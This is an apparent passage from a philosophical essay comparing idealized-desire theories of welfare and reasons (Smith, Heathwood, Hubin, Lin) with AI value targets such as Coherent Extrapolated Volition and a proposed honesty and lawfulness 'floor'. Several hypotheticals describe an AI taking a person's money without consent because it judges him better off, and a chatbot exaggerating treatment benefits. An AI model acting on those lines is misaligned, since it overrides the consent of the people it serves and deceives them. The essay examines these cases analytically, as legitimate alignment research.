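Smith (2024) abandons this argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist (who thinks, roughly, that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another). Each studies the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a different coherent set of desires. Smith can't say which started from better premises without already knowing what is worth wanting, which is what he was trying to establish.

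His newer argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is something that can find out what the world is like and realize its desires in it.
2. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and an ideal agent has both of these capacities to the full. It also has them *robustly*, which means that it would keep and use them even if its desires or circumstances were somewhat different.
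3. An agent's capacities aren't robust if their future depends on what the agent happens to want now. So an ideal agent must want, for its own sake, to keep its capacities and not to interfere with its later use of them.
4. An agent's capacities aren't robust if they depend on what other people happen to want, either. So ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
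5. What people have reason to do is what their ideal counterparts would want them to do in their actual circumstances.
6. So everyone has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they happen to want.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose a novelist wants to believe that her book is good. To be sure of satisfying this desire, she has to believe the book is good whether or not it is, so she can't also be sure of knowing the truth, which requires following the evidence. In the 2013 version of the argument, Smith resolves the conflict by giving the ideal agent a stronger desire not to interfere with her own ability to find things out, now or later. If the novelist destroyed every bad review so that she could never learn the truth, she would make herself a worse agent in the future.

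Other people can also deceive or obstruct her, and she needed their help to develop her abilities. If they leave her alone only because they currently feel like it, she is vulnerable to a change in their mood. This is why the fourth premise places ideal agents among other ideal agents.

"Helping" here means only ensuring that agents have these capacities, not that they are happy. But the two desires cover more than one might expect. Smith discusses a young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't bother to go. He has given her a false belief, and she has spent an evening acting on it instead of doing something else she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless, and that she needs a powerful man to get ahead, has damaged the abilities he should have helped her develop.

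The argument also implies that the torturer lacks a desire that any ideal agent would have, though he may have no false beliefs. Infants and many animals are agents in Smith's sense, and extreme pain can leave an agent unable to act. The torturer can't object that stopping him would interfere with his own desires, because Smith protects only the desires that people can realize without interfering with others.

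The implications for Cal are less clear. By 2025 Smith held that people have three reasons to weigh: to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever they want. On this view, the best option is the one whose mix of these is closest to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal. Smith accepts that this leaves the weights vague, and suggests that people could settle them partly by further argument and partly by agreeing on social rules. In the earlier model, he gives a reason to think Cal's *w* should be above zero, but it is already 0.01, and he doesn't show whether that is enough.

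### From oneself to other people

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, objects to several of these steps. The most important objection here is to the move from caring about one's own future to caring about everyone. In 2013 Smith supported this move by arguing that I directly control only what I believe and want now, so I can influence my later beliefs and desires only in the way that I can influence yours. Bukoski replies that my future self is still me, and you aren't. Unless Smith has an argument that this difference is irrelevant, he seems to be assuming the impartiality that he set out to prove.

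Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, answers on Smith's behalf, though she isn't convinced that his project succeeds. She thinks his argument requires only that I can affect both my future self and other people and may depend on both, not that they are alike in every relevant way. If I damage the abilities of someone whose help I will need next year, I damage my own prospects too. I could in principle come to depend on anyone, so an ideal agent who wants to be completely safe has to care about everyone's abilities.

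This avoids assuming impartiality, but it makes concern for others look like self-protection. A dictator who was secure against everyone in all but the most far-fetched circumstances would have little need of it. Premise 4 also has a gap. The safety of my abilities depends on *other people* not interfering with me, and I would be at least as safe if they were kind and I were not. Smith closes the gap by making ideal company part of being ideal, so that if you have to be good company for me, I have to be good company for you. That is an attractive picture of how people should live together, but a selfish person could reasonably ask why an excellent agent has to live that way.

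Bukoski also questions whether agents must be robust at all. A good missile destroys itself when it hits its target, so a thing can be excellent of its kind without lasting. Lindeman replies that even the missile's guidance system has to last until its job is done, and that an agent's job is never done. For example, we can't finish caring for our families in the way we can finish eating a peach.

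Bukoski also questions the word "ideal", arguing that a perfect example of an agent may not be the same as a fully rational person, and that Smith's theory of reasons was about the fully rational person. Lindeman answers that someone without the protective desires might sabotage their own thinking, as the novelist is tempted to. If they still reached the right view about what is desirable, they would be lucky, and a fully rational person shouldn't have to rely on luck.

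Enoch objects to constitutivism in general, and returns to the objection in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, which examines Smith's version. Even if the torturer agrees that he is a poor agent, he could say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the standards that Smith attributes to agents. Someone would then have to give him a reason to be an agent instead. This is less of a problem for AI designers, who don't need the torturer's agreement, but they still need their own reason to adopt Smith's ideal.

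### Why a sacrifice should not count as a benefit

Suppose some argument of this kind succeeds, and the ideal version of Cal has a *w* of 0.1. With *b* at 20, this ideal version wants the actual Cal to give. If a full-information theory uses it as the judge, the theory implies that giving is good *for Cal*. But by giving, the actual Cal loses a unit of benefit and gets nothing he wanted in return.

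Theories of this type have trouble with sacrifice even without added altruism. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, discusses Mark Overvold's 1980 example of a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college and whose only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time but got over it and had a long, satisfying life. The father preferred to die even though he knew all this.

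This is obviously a sacrifice. But if the best life for someone is the one they would prefer when fully informed, then the early death was best for him and he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies whenever people act voluntarily and know what they are giving up, so the theory makes informed self-sacrifice impossible. Brandt, who had defended such a view, later accepted the criticism.

Overvold's solution was to count only desires that involve the person themselves. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If my strongest desire tonight is for my team to win, and it wins, then surely something has gone well for me, even though I wasn't playing.

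Heathwood's own solution is to count all of a person's desires, but to add up how far the father gets what he wants while living each life, rather than ask which life he prefers. The longer life contains decades of satisfied desires, enough to outweigh his disappointment about the college, so it is better for him. He can therefore prefer a life that is worse for him. Similarly, a good Samaritan might choose a life of toil so that everyone else can flourish, even though she knows a life of decadence would satisfy many more of her own desires.

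A single evening is a harder case. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. On Heathwood's theory, this is a sacrifice if at the disco she would have become absorbed in the music and satisfied more of her desires. If she would instead have spent the night there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, volunteering was better for her. Heathwood accepts this result and points out that Alice can deserve praise even if she gave up nothing overall.

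That seems reasonable to say about Alice, who really does want to be at the soup kitchen, but much less reasonable to say about Cal. If we give him an ideal desire with a *w* of 0.1 and count how far his life satisfies it, we credit him with 2 units for the strangers' gain and subtract 1 for his loss. The theory then implies that he is 1 unit better off, although he doesn't have the desire and would rather have kept the money. Heathwood's method can count the father's act as a sacrifice because a long life contains so many other desires, but it can't do the same for Cal's if we have built the altruism into the desires it counts.

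The problem disappears if the ideal is a standard of what is right. Firth's observer might approve of Cal's giving, and we could still say that it leaves Cal worse off. Harsanyi excludes malice from the total that society should promote without having to say that cruelty never benefits the cruel person. Smith lists doing what one wants and helping as separate reasons, and the two can conflict. Each of them can say that an act was right even though it left the person who did it much worse off.

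Carlsmith draws a related contrast between what people want and what is good for them. Carlsmith would choose a 5% higher chance that humanity one day creates a utopia over a luxury cruise, even without ever seeing the utopia. The cruise might well be better *for* Carlsmith, but a benefactor who booked it would be promoting Carlsmith's welfare and ignoring Carlsmith's wishes, much as an AI would if it told the informed Ann to keep her money.

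### Where altruism belongs in an AI's goal

Designers who want an AI to be altruistic can have it measure each person's benefit as it is and care about everyone's benefit, or they can add altruism to each person's idealized wishes and have the AI serve those wishes. The second option has a surprising result if the AI simply adds the wishes up.

Let *u*ᵢ be the benefit that an option brings to person *i*, and suppose that there are *n* people. If we give everyone the same weight *w* on everyone else's benefit, then the strength of person *i*'s idealized wish for the option is

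*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *w* × (the sum of everyone else's *u*).

Adding this up over all *n* people gives

Σ*U*ᵢ = (1 + *w*(*n* − 1)) × Σ*u*ᵢ.

The factor in front is the same for every option, so the option with the highest total of altruistic wishes also has the highest total of plain benefit. Making everyone equally altruistic therefore doesn't change what the AI does if it already gives everyone's benefit equal weight.

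The altruism does make a difference if the AI also considers individuals. Suppose a rule forbids it to leave anyone worse off without their consent. If it measures Cal's actual benefit, taking his money leaves him 1 unit worse off, so it has to ask him first. If it treats his idealized wish as a measure of his good, it calculates that he gains 1 unit and takes the money without asking. It would have broken the rule in any ordinary sense, even though everyone was better off by its own calculations.

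Adding altruism also matters if the AI acts only where people's wishes agree, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Cal and the strangers disagree about his money when each cares mainly about their own benefit. With a *w* of 0.1 for everyone, Cal's wish for the transfer has a strength of +1 and the strangers' wish, if we treat them as one person, has a strength of 19.9. They now agree, so the AI can act. This may help explain the appeal of a fallback that Yudkowsky considered, which adds altruism in case informed people stay selfish. The agreement would depend on how much altruism the designers added. At a *w* of 0.04, Cal's wish would have a strength of −0.2, and he would still want to keep his money.

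## The case for following people's own wish to be better

When a designer sets everyone's *w* to 0.1, the designer chooses the number, but 0.1 is also the weight Ben already wishes he had. An AI could serve Ben as if he had that weight and leave Cal's unchanged, and its designer wouldn't need a view about how generous people ought to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) builds this kind of change into a full goal for an AI.

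The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. We readily say that Fred "wants" box B, because a Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the real one. But suppose Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI, and we use his volition to decide how to program one. He would need years of education, and small accidents along the way could produce Freds who wrote quite different programs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

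### What each clause changes

CEV acts on what humanity would wish if four things were true of us. The first, that we "knew more", is informational idealization. It changes Fred's choice from box A to box B without changing his desire for the diamond.

The second condition is that we "thought faster". For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought they would find a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. They still want the banana, so only their reasoning has improved. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking smarter, with extra neurons if necessary. A large increase in intelligence could also change what a person cares about.

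Yudkowsky's third condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", changes motives directly. He thinks everyone has parts of themselves that they would change if they could, so the AI should take account of what people want to want.

The last clause is that we "had grown up farther together". People mature among others, so the AI has to predict how they would argue with and influence one another. Growing up together changes people's social surroundings, which in turn change both their beliefs and their motives. Yudkowsky wants the prediction to include social forces that make people nicer, and suggests that CEV might not bother to model others, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. He says elsewhere in the paper that these forces count if people want them to, so the clause still follows people's own wishes, but only just, because the selection sounds like a designer's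 preference for niceness.

People's wishes about themselves also matter under a less famous clause, which has the AI extrapolate us "as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out Fred's volition, the AI asks whether he wants a given desire to count towards it. Harriet, who dislikes her own sadism, could have it excluded this way even if nobody could imagine her without it. Harsanyi also excluded malice from the total, but here the person who has the malice chooses to exclude it.

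### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky explains the third clause with a second story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Yudkowsky would not help regardless, but he sets Steve's interests aside and asks only whether killing Steve would help *Fred*.

Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind finds something else:

1. Fred hates Steve, and the talk of protecting people is a rationalization.
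2. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
3. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.
4. If Fred hated Steve less, he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

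The first two findings might be enough to save Steve without changing Fred's motives. Fred is wrong about why he wants Steve dead. If he saw that the reason was hatred, his own principle would rule out the killing, even if he still hated Steve. To isolate the third clause, we have to take away the principle. Suppose Fred thinks hatred is a perfectly good reason to kill, but still hopes to stop hating people one day. More self-knowledge wouldn't save Steve from this Fred. Steve would be safe only if the AI followed Fred's wish and acted for the man he hopes to become.

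The fourth finding is weaker than it looks, because almost any change of motive can produce someone who approves of it afterwards. If the AI had imagined Fred with more hatred and fewer scruples, that Fred might have been embarrassed that he ever hesitated. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an account on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes a similar point with a pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds. It would be a mistake to reason that taking the pill is fine because the murders will be all right afterwards. Fred's later horror at the plan matters because today's Fred wanted to change in that direction.

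### Human, humane and how far to go

Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. "Humane" ordinarily means kind, but his definition includes kindness only if people wish to be kind. He hopes they do, and writes that extrapolation seeks out the light in human nature, though he adds that he isn't sure about this part.

He also gives three rough measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation:

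- *Spread* is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

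A wish to be better can reduce spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. The wish can also increase spread, because a person who hasn't decided what kind of person to become has also left thousands of smaller decisions open.

Following people's wish to be better tends to add distance between their present and idealized selves. If Fred has chosen the wrong box, we can open both and show him. If he hates Steve, the reasons for sparing Steve may be obvious only to a Fred who hates him less, and we have only the present Fred to convince. Yudkowsky calls the distance in the Steve case medium. He suspects that we would call it short if people routinely edited their own minds, because we would then think of regret after an edit much as we think of regret after opening the wrong box. After enough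 improvements, though, the self a person wishes to be may become too alien for the present self to understand.

How far an extrapolated wish is from what a person wants now affects what others may do with it. Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend should extrapolate your wishes no further than you would readily agree to, because people are poor at extrapolating each other and too fond of meddling for others' good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, another human should accept that. An AI that could read Fred's mind might go further, but it should need more certainty to act on a distant wish than to hold back because of one. In Yudkowsky's example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with it, though it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already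 exist.

This rule could treat Fred and Ben differently even if they are equally sincere in wishing to improve. The better Fred says "don't", so the AI only has to refuse to help with a murder. But the better Ben says "give my money away", and to follow him, the AI would have to do something specific that the actual Ben isn't doing.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the rule before the paper came out. In a passage he calls "already obsolete", he explains that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world to live in. He decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged to the second, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with something better. He did not withdraw the clause about wished-for motives.

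### Why knowledge comes first

Samantha Atkins, whose question Yudkowsky answers in the paper, suggested that a few unusual people might have a better vision than humanity as a whole, perhaps one that most people would share once they became wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can learn what "wise" means only from people's own judgments. It can't begin by asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because it would need the definition to work out who that wiser person is. He illustrates the problem with an invented word, "flongy", since nobody can say how they would define it if they were flongier.

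But the AI can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, because that question doesn't use the word. It can then imagine you as wiser in the sense you chose, and ask that person for a definition, and so on. The extrapolation has to climb from the foothills of your current self, as Yudkowsky puts it, and cannot hang from a summit that nobody has located. (He strongly disliked the related idea of giving wiser and kinder people more votes.)

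The same applies to motives, since "what would you want if you were kinder?" needs a standard of kindness. Write *p*₀ for the actual person, *K*(*p*) for person *p* with more knowledge and time to think, and *M*(*p*) for person *p* with the motives *p* wishes to have. Then

*p*₁ = *M*(*K*(*p*₀)), *p*₂ = *M*(*K*(*p*₁)), and so on,

until the AI reaches someone who wants no further change, if it ever does.

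This argument is a good objection to starting from an undefined ideal, but it doesn't quite show that *K* has to come before *M*. Ben wishes right now that his weight were 0.1, so *M*(*p*₀) is well defined, and the AI can change Ben's motives first and inform him afterwards without any circularity.

The result can depend on whether the AI raises Ben's weight before or after telling him that *b* is 20. While Ben believes that *b* is 2, he can wish for a weight of 0.1 at no cost, because it would never lead him to give. If the AI raises his weight first, he gives once he learns that *b* is 20. But if it tells him about *b* first, he learns that a weight of 0.1 would lead him to give his money away. He might then decide that 0.04 is generous enough, which makes giving worth 0.8, and keep his money.

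*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) gives a counterexample in which Hitler gains godlike knowledge and self-control. If he gets the knowledge first, he may learn that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, and drop his antisemitism. If he gets the self-control first, he may worry that his values could drift, and lock in his Nazi ideals so that no later fact can change them. One commenter objects that this would be foolish by Hitler's own standards, because if he hated Jews only for what he thought they did, making that hatred a permanent goal would compete with whatever he really cared about. The objection is reasonable for a calculating Hitler, but it assumes that he could tell which of his hatreds were means and which were ends, and he may have been especially bad at judging that.

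Putting knowledge first makes Hitler better but may make Ben stingier, so the best reason for that order can't be that it produces nicer people. The best reason is closer to Sobel's reason for informing desires in the first place. Ben originally wished for a kind of generosity that he wrongly imagined would require no sacrifice, and an AI that held him to that wish would be serving a version of Ben who exists only in his imagination.

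A strict order may also be impossible to follow. The same essay points out that someone who receives all the facts before their reasoning improves may interpret them with confirmation bias, and that making a person more rational already changes them. Yudkowsky would have accepted a procedure that tried a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement. A commenter on the 2026 essay argues that the AI should consider every order and treat the differences as spread. Hitler's volition would then be very uncertain, and the AI would act only on what the different versions shared.

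### Why not simply leave out the hatred?

All this machinery could seem unnecessary. A programmer might extrapolate people's compassion, leave out their hatred, and save a lot of trouble.

Yudkowsky answers by asking how the programmer knows that compassion is the emotion to keep. The programmer used a human brain to judge that compassion is better, and that judgment is part of what the AI extrapolates when it considers our wish to be better people. He would rather build in the ability to judge emotions than a list of approved ones. He gives a similar answer to those who think that most people are rotten. They must be comparing people with an image of something nicer, and that image came from a human mind, so the AI should look for it there.

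The reply works well where people share the programmer's judgment. Harriet already wants her sadism gone, so a programmer who removed it would only add the risk of removing the wrong thing. But her colleague enjoys the same sadism and has no wish to lose it. The two designs produce different results for him, and he is the sort of person the programmer was worried about. Yudkowsky accepted this, and argued that anyone who adjusts the procedure to get the result they think is right might as well abandon it. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he would have let the programmers try a few other starting points if the first attempt turned out badly.

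### People who wish to be harder

We can reverse Fred's case by imagining Gus, who comes from a family that admires revenge. Gus pities Steve, but he considers pity a weakness and hopes to outgrow it. An AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger as he ages, and that a Gus without pity would kill Steve and be ashamed of having once held back. If Fred's volition excludes the murder because of what Fred wishes to become, then by the same reasoning Gus's volition seems to include it.

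The earlier model can also describe such a person. Suppose Dee has a *w* of 0.1 and wishes it were 0.01. With informational idealization alone, she learns that *b* is 20, so giving is worth 2 to her and she gives. If the AI then also grants her wish, giving is worth 0.2 to her and she stops.

Some wishes of this kind rest on mistakes. Dee may want to care less because people keep taking advantage of her. If so, she really wants to be better at saying no, and might prefer that once she saw the difference. Gus may believe that merciful families get attacked. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could give up that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. If Gus would change his mind in the same way, putting knowledge first protects Steve.

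It protects him less well if Gus simply admires hardness. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that good and bad characters can both sustain themselves, because kind people wish to stay kind and might use new tools to become kinder, while callous people see no reason to start caring. Self-endorsed change would then push people further apart. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people like Gus exist. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that even notorious leaders would mostly want good things after enough reflection. A commenter replied by describing acquaintances, many of them winners of scholarships for "leadership potential", who relish crushing other people's wills and boast of being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport. But a boast is poor evidence of what someone wants to be on reflection, and it may depend a lot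 on the audience.

Yudkowsky's main protection comes from other people's wishes. In 2004 he observed that hostile wishes tend to cancel out, because each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up, because they loved everyone. Steve's wish to live would also count against Gus's wish, and the AI should find it easier to block a plan than to carry one out. This might well save Steve, but it would do so by outvoting Gus, since the part of the proposal that deals with Gus alone does not favor mercy. The protection also works best when people's hatreds have different targets. If a million people like Gus all wished to be harder on the same small group, their wishes would add up too.

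### People who can't agree with themselves

Many people don't have one settled wish about who to be. Let *g*(*w*) be the weight that a person would wish for if their current weight were *w*. Ben's case is simple because *g*(0.01) = 0.1 and, we can suppose, *g*(0.1) = 0.1, so following his wish moves his weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and then leaves it there.

Ed never settles on a value. At 0.01 he is ashamed of his selfishness and wishes he were at 0.1, but at 0.1 he feels like a doormat and wishes he were at 0.01. Yudkowsky describes this kind of muddle with his banana example. An AI that picked either value would be making the choice for Ed.

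Fia always wishes that she cared twice as much as she does. Starting from 0.01, she passes the threshold for giving on the third step, at 0.08, and on the seventh reaches 1.28, where she counts a stranger's benefit above her own. Each version of her approves of the next, but the first might be appalled by the last, and the AI can't tell from her wishes where to stop. Yudkowsky suggests going far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, while letting more distant selves object. That might put Fia's stopping point somewhere in the middle, but it would also make the answer depend partly on everyone else.

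If someone else is torn between becoming a devoted doctor and a ruthless financier, and would be content as either, the AI should wait. LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when an extrapolation could reach several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide itself.

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argued that the clause about wished-for selves makes agreement *between* people harder as well. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may be equally polite to their neighbours, and we can infer little about their daily behaviour from their ideologies. If asked to redesign the universe, they would disagree completely, and quite possibly produce worlds that the others would find hellish. Armstrong thinks people's ideas of who they wish they were come mostly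 from this grander way of thinking. He would first find what humanity agrees on, then extrapolate.

A reply under Armstrong's post, apparently from Yudkowsky, gives those grand ideals less authority. It argues that the AI should imagine a person who expects the same things to happen as the AI does, and ask what that person would choose in concrete situations they have to live in. The AI shouldn't tell the fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and then model the shouting match that follows. When someone asked whether this had always been the plan, the answer was that it hadn't been explicit at the time, and that the right balance between "verbal decision and urges" was still unclear.

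That admission matters for Fred, whose stated principles and hopes conflict with his urge to kill Steve. The 2004 paper gave priority to the principles, but people's principles can themselves be mistaken. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes Bob, who wrongly believes that his moral views taken together forbid abortion, because a leftover from his Christian upbringing distorts his judgment. If Bob can be wrong about what his own values imply, he can presumably be wrong about who he wishes to be, so the AI can't just take his word for it.

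### What became of the clause

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* no longer includes the clause about the people we wished we were. It describes extrapolating a person in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more *reflectivity*, which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. Its opening summary is slightly broader, referring to what people would want if they had better "self-control or self-modification ability". LessWrong's wiki page, edited as recently as April 2026, still gives the 2004 wording.

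Much of what the old clause did for Fred now falls under self-knowledge. Arbital's example is a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of their heart. A printout of their emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and seeing it would change their mind. This is Fred's rationalization with lower stakes, and correcting it requires no change of motive.

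Self-knowledge helps Harriet less, because she already knows about her sadism. Self-control might keep her from acting on it, and the ability to modify herself might let her remove it. But giving someone that ability is different from making the change for them, as Ben's case shows. Suppose he knows that *b* is 20 and receives a dial that sets his own *w*. Each time he gives, he loses 1, and at his present weight the strangers' gain is worth 0.2 to him. By his present desires, turning the dial to 0.1 would therefore leave him 0.8 worse off per gift. His wish to be generous still favors turning it. The 2004 clause treats that wish as decisive and goes straight to the generous Ben. On the later account, Ben has to turn the dial himself, and he may find that he would rather go on *wishing* he were generous. Arbital acknowledges this gap, noting that self-control raises the question of which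 parts of a person should control the others.

The later account still requires people's endorsement, but more for how they change than for who they become. An AI that showed someone every possible argument might find spinning patterns that hack the brain, and these shouldn't count as persuasion. Arbital therefore proposes that the AI separate valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, using conditions we would endorse. Cal, who has no wish to be different, could accept such conditions and still end up different.

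Arbital gives no reason for dropping the old clause, but one of its examples suggests a possible motive. In that example, ancient Greeks who programmed an AI with their own values would have told it to seek glorious deaths in battle. A Greek who wished to be a better person might well have wanted to be more skilled at killing. Arbital argues that we can't define moral progress by its destination, which we don't know, and should define it by the kinds of change that count as improvement, such as learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding ourselves. The self a person wishes to be is also a destination, and the person choosing it may not know much yet.

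Yudkowsky revised a different part of the account in 2023. Arbital had suggested combining people's extrapolated wishes through a parliament of delegates who bargain with each other. In one version, each side has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who truly want others to suffer. Suppose 1% of the population would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not building hell. In a note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this starting point for bargaining, and added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement anyway.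 Arbital already advised against CEV as a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. The problem is especially serious for a target that respects people's wishes about themselves, because someone who wants to build hell, and is glad to want this, would still want it after self-endorsed idealization.

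## The case for relying on something other than idealized people

Both kinds of idealization leave the decision to someone who doesn't exist, such as Lonnie-Plus or a Fred who no longer hates Steve. Some philosophers think people's real desires are enough, as long as whoever is trying to satisfy them has the facts. Several recent AI proposals rely instead on fixed standards, on real people's judgments about which values are wiser, or on the norms of a job. But anyone using these approaches still has to decide at some point what counts as better information or a better motive.

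### Keeping the desires people already have

A theorist can justify stopping a thirsty person from drinking a glass of bleach by appealing to desires the person already has, without imagining a better-informed version of them. Chris Heathwood makes a similar point in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). Satisfying a desire can leave someone worse off overall if it frustrates enough of their other desires. The thirsty person wants to avoid agony and to be alive next week, and drinking the bleach would frustrate both. Alternatively, the theorist can count only intrinsic desires, in which case the person loses nothing by not getting the glass, which they wanted only as a means.

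Donald Hubin similarly argues that reasons for action depend on what people actually want. This seems to give Harriet a reason to sabotage her co-worker, because her sadistic desire is real. In *Desires, Whims and Values* (Hubin 2003), he considers a version that avoids this result by separating people's values from their other desires. On this version, a desire, even a whim, gives a person a reason to act unless it conflicts with their own values. Harriet already disapproves of her sadism, so her actual values are enough to disqualify it.

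Someone who has never tasted pineapple is a harder case, because they have no desire for it yet. Eden Lin (2019), in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize*, proposes that whether something is good for you in a possible life depends on your attitude toward it in that same life. If you eat pineapple in one possible life and love it there, it is good for you in that life, even if you are indifferent to it in a life without pineapple. Lin can therefore agree with Sobel about pineapple by appealing to the attitude of an ordinary person who eats it, rather than that of a fully informed person.

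These theories leave information out of the definition of a person's good, but anyone who acts on them still needs it. An AI that used facts only to find means to people's intrinsic desires would again replace *P* and keep *U*, with the same results for Ann and Cal. This target differs from informed wishes only where facts would change an intrinsic desire. If vividly picturing the strangers' lives would raise Cal's *w* to 0.06, an informed Cal would give, but this target uses the actual Cal's *w* of 0.01.

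Lin's view needs a different calculation, because the desires that count depend on the outcome:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*ₒ(*o*),

where *U*ₒ stands for the desires the person would have while living in outcome *o*. An AI that maximized this could give Cal a life he would like, or it could change what he likes. If it made him love bottle tops, it could satisfy him very cheaply. Lin was offering a theory of welfare and not instructions for a machine, but designers who borrowed the theory would need a rule about which changes of desire the AI may cause. To write that rule, they would have to judge which motives, or which ways of acquiring them, are acceptable.

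Nor do actual desires exclude cruelty. Hubin's distinction does nothing about Harriet's colleague, who approves of his own sadism.

### A floor that wishes cannot lower

One response is to set limits that no one's wishes can override, however well informed or well meant. *Position*, whose subtitle is *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argues for four: accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. Its concern is that a model might reflect everyone's values, whereas AI developers often worry that a model will reflect only some people's. For example, roughly 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

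The argument holds even if these people have good characters. Where officials expect bribes, paying them may be sensible. Once enough people regard bribery as normal, honest officials find it harder to survive, and the next generation learns to see it as normal too. An AI that adapted to local preferences would write the polite note that accompanies a bribe, and so help preserve a system that many of its users would like to escape.

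The paper wants developers to test each part of the floor against something other than approval:

- *Accuracy* answers to reality, for example through forecasting scores.
- *Competence* answers to results. A business plan is good if the business survives, even if its owner hated reading the plan.
- *Honesty* answers to the model's own estimates. A model that is 60% sure shouldn't sound certain.
- *Lawfulness* answers to whether rules apply predictably and to everyone. An AI shouldn't fabricate evidence or arrange bribes, though it may refuse lawful requests too.

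These four can conflict. *Position* therefore makes competence the objective and treats the other three as constraints, so the AI looks for the most useful answer among those that are accurate, honest and lawful. If there is no such answer, it refuses. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of finishing a treatment if a chatbot describes it truthfully, and an 80% chance if the chatbot exaggerates the benefits. If honesty were only one consideration among several, a large enough gain in health would justify the lie. As a constraint, honesty rules the lie out, although the chatbot can still choose which true things to emphasize. It may also draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. The paper describes this tolerance of spin as a compromise, since people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking.

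*Position* claims that this floor has an advantage over CEV. If idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but an AI with this floor would not. It also points out that CEV already relies on half of the floor, accuracy and competence, because an AI needs both to work out what people would want if they "knew more". Developers can test both now, without first solving the problem of extrapolation.

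The argument for the floor is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so people with very different ends can all accept them. This works well for accuracy but less well for honesty, since a fraudster would often do better with an assistant that lies. Even if honesty is useful to society as a whole, its usefulness can't easily explain why an AI should refuse the rare lie that does more good than harm. The paper grants that honesty and lawfulness may not serve every set of goals.

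The paper's other justification for the floor is that it captures what people "aspire to when reflecting" on the AI they would want to encounter. This relies on idealized people again. Someone who enjoys flattery but wishes for an honest adviser resembles Ben, who is selfish but wishes he weren't. The paper also calls for AI systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences, which is informational idealization. So although the floor limits what idealized wishes can change, those wishes are part of its justification.

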